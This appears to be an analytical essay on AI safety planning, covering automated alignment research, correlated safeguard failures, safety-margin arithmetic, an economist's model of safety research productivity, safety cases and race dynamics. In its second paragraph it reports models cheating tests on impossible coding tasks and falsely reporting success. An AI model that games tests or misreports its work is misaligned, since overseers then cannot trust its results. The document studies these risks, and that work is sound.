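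In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a problem with using AIs to do alignment research that remains even if the AIs are not trying to deceive anyone. They argue that the research depends on judgments that people are bad at checking, such as whether a model that behaves well in a test will still do so when it has real power. If developers train these AIs to win human approval, the mistakes that survive will be the ones people tend to miss.

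They cite two models released earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. People could catch these errors fairly easily by running the code, but they have no similar check for a mistaken argument that a superintelligence is safe. Anthropic's automated tester, which beat human testers at finding ways past the company's safeguards, also worked on a problem where success was easy to recognise.

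Bowkis and colleagues also worry about counting the same evidence several times. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is misaligned, and ten studies look for misalignment, each of which would miss it half the time. If the studies are independent and none finds anything, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to about 0.1 percent. But if they share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and all of them would miss the problem if it were wrong, the chance falls only to about 9 percent. Another hundred studies that relied on the same assumption would barely reduce it.

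Layers of protection can fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes.

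This shows how a company could believe it had met its safety date and be wrong. AI may still be able to help with alignment, and Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to test how well AI systems handle such judgments, for example by having them continue real research projects whose results they have not seen.

### The safety margin

The safety margin is the date a dangerous capability arrives minus the date the matching safety method is ready. Suppose a company plans to have the method ready in month 24 and expects the capability in month 30, which leaves a margin of six months. The two dates have standard deviations of 10 and 8 months. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the margin has a standard deviation of √(10² + 8²), or about 12.8 months. The method is then ready only after the capability arrives about 32 percent of the time, even if both estimates are right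 on average.

Suppose safety work takes 50 percent longer than planned, a smaller overrun than the students had with their theses, and the capability arrives 20 percent early.

| What happens on average | Safety ready | Capability arrives | Margin | Chance that safety is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates are right | Month 24 | Month 30 | +6 months | 32% |
| Capability comes 20 percent early | Month 24 | Month 24 | 0 | 50% |
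| Safety takes half as long again | Month 36 | Month 30 | −6 months | 68% |
| Both errors | Month 36 | Month 24 | −12 months | 83% |

To be 90 percent sure of having the method in time, the company would need an average margin of more than 16 months, so even with unbiased estimates it should plan to finish safety work before month 14.

The errors in the two dates may not be independent. If a general speed-up in AI research brought both dates forward, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the chance from 32 percent to 26 percent. If early capability instead distracted the safety staff, a correlation of −0.5 would raise it from 32 percent to 35 percent. Getting the average dates wrong would change the chance much more.

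A more serious problem is that a normal distribution assumes the safety method will eventually work. If there is a 20 percent chance that it never will, the 32 percent chance rises to 46 percent. There is no good reference class for estimating that 20 percent.

Help from AI can also shrink the margin. Suppose that from month 12, AI doubles the speed of both safety and capability research. The safety method is then ready in month 18 and the capability arrives in month 21, so the margin falls from six months to three. If AI instead makes capability research three times as fast but safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the capability arrives in month 18 and the safety method in month 20, two months later. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect AI to speed up capability research more, since researchers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable but cannot directly measure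 whether it would be safe with real power.

### How productive is safety research?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei calls for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He also argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan regards this as a reason for optimism, but argues that it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

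Gan, an economist, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that number. One possibility is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. The other is a limit on how far development can fall behind its original schedule, so that a rival does not catch up.

In his model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research. Danger comes both from having a powerful model in use and from the step to a stronger one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both:

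monthly hazard = (hazard of the current model + hazard of advancing) × e^(−S).

Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

Gan takes most of his figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. The deadline is 30 months, 12 more than the company needs at full speed. The ceiling is about 5 percent a month for three companies combined.

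Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times this ceiling, so research would have to halve it about 5.8 times. At Gan's central estimate of research productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months if the company uses all its computing power for safety. The whole task then takes at least 17 months, which fits within the 30 allowed. If research is half as productive, the task takes at least 34 months, and the company cannot keep both promises under any policy. It can keep both only if research is at least 57 percent as productive as the central estimate.

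That calculation leaves no computing power for anything else, so Gan also looks for a plan a company could follow. The company does only safety research for the first year, then resumes development. Because its computing power quadruples in that year, it can repeat its original progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it uses the rest for safety research, it can keep both promises as long as productivity is at least 69 percent of the central estimate. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months.

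A regulator who trusted the central estimate could choose a much cheaper plan, with seven and a half months of safety research at the start and some service for customers after that. This plan just meets the hazard ceiling if the estimate is right, but if the true figure is 69 percent of the estimate, the final hazard will be more than four times the ceiling. Under Gan's equation, optimism about safety research is unusually harmful because an error in S changes the hazard exponentially.

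Gan also uses the model to test whether safety research should wait until better AI can do it. In the main scenario, a one-year safety pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Waiting helps if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge loses its value along the way. Even then, starting at the best time, just after month 9, leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for starting immediately. Even if Amodei is right about productivity, there may be little reason to postpone safety work.

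These numbers are only as reliable as the judgments behind them. Gan notes that other forecasters put the full-speed risk much lower, at 5 to 25 percent. Lower figures do not change the productivity limits if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. Gan also assumes that regulators can measure the hazard and that lessons from weak models will continue to protect people from strong ones, which is much of what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about. If half of those lessons are lost as models improve, Gan's plan needs research to be more productive than his central estimate.

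The project would still be unsafe if it met the ceiling, because a 5 percent monthly risk compounds to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months.

### Dates, conditions and safety cases

A company whose safety method is late can release the system anyway or wait. In the safety-margin example with both errors, a company that releases as soon as the capability arrives doesn't have the method ready 83 percent of the time. A company that won't release without the method waits 13 months on average. It would have waited less than three months if its estimates had been right on average.

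As under Anthropic's original policy, the condition turns a bad forecast into a delay, which also has option value. But a company that faces a much longer wait than it expected will be tempted to relax the condition, as Anthropic later did. Gan finds the same trade-off. Rules that fix how a company divides its computing power keep development on a predictable schedule but let the risk vary. A ceiling controls the risk, but requires 25 months of delay if safety research is half as productive as expected, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

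A condition works only if the developer is willing to hold a model back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists this willingness among the choices that determine the risk, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. He is surely right that careful work can change the odds. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A founder who says that effort can improve the odds still has to estimate them.

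The condition also needs a good test. One option is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and several AI companies have adopted versions of it. Its main advantage over a list of test scores is that developers must explain why the results support their conclusion, so reviewers can look for weak steps in the argument.

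Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Aircraft engineers build a safety case throughout design and use, and their decisions along the way are part of the evidence. AI developers tend to write theirs after development and to argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could produce "paper safety", in which a safety case is used to approve decisions the company has already made. They also report an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

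Greenblatt's worry seems reasonable, because a team that has to argue for release will tend to look for reasons to release. One proposal is that reviewers also read an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities have considered and rejected risk cases. They would rather begin the safety case at the start of development. Starting early would also help with schedules, because a company would discover a missing safety method while it still had time to change the design.

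Someone also has to judge whether the company has met the condition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Slowing the race could benefit the company in the lead. That does not make Amodei's proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to let outsiders judge the evidence.

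### Whether competition justifies optimism

Developers often say that if they wait, a careless rival will overtake them, and this pressure is real. Dung and Mai call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax", and note that the higher it is, the more reason developers have to avoid it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the more a company automates its research, the more each remaining human check slows it down.

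Suppose a careful developer's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 60 percent chance. If launching first would stop the rival from launching, the careful developer should probably launch, because that reduces the risk from 60 percent to 20. As in the launch example, she would make the same choice with a calibrated estimate, so believing that the risk is 5 percent does not improve her decision.

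If the rival will launch anyway, her own launch raises the combined risk from 60 to 68 percent, assuming the two risks are independent. A developer who puts her own risk at 5 percent will think the combined risk rises only to 62 percent, and may decide that the benefits of her product justify the increase.

A false forecast can also make her refuse an offer that would end the race. Suppose her rival offers to stop if she spends another year on safety, and that the extra work would cut her risk of catastrophe by three-quarters. On a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 100, the extra year is a loss of 10. At the true risk of 20 percent, the work prevents an expected loss of 15, so she should accept. If she believes the risk is 5 percent, she will expect the work to prevent a loss of only 3.75 and will refuse.

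Such agreements may be hard to reach. In exercises run by the AI Futures Project, AI systems sometimes asked for more time to make their successors safe, and Kokotajlo reports that the simulated chief executives overruled them. Real executives may be more cautious, and OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down. Expressing support is easier than slowing down, but their responses suggest that developers should not assume their rivals will refuse.

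The companies' own statements are some evidence against another possible defense of optimism, that developers need a hopeful forecast to work hard enough to compete. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company leader's admission that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree", yet the companies are still recruiting staff and building stronger models. Their leaders may be more hopeful in private, but they can evidently admit in public that the problem is unsolved and still keep their companies working.
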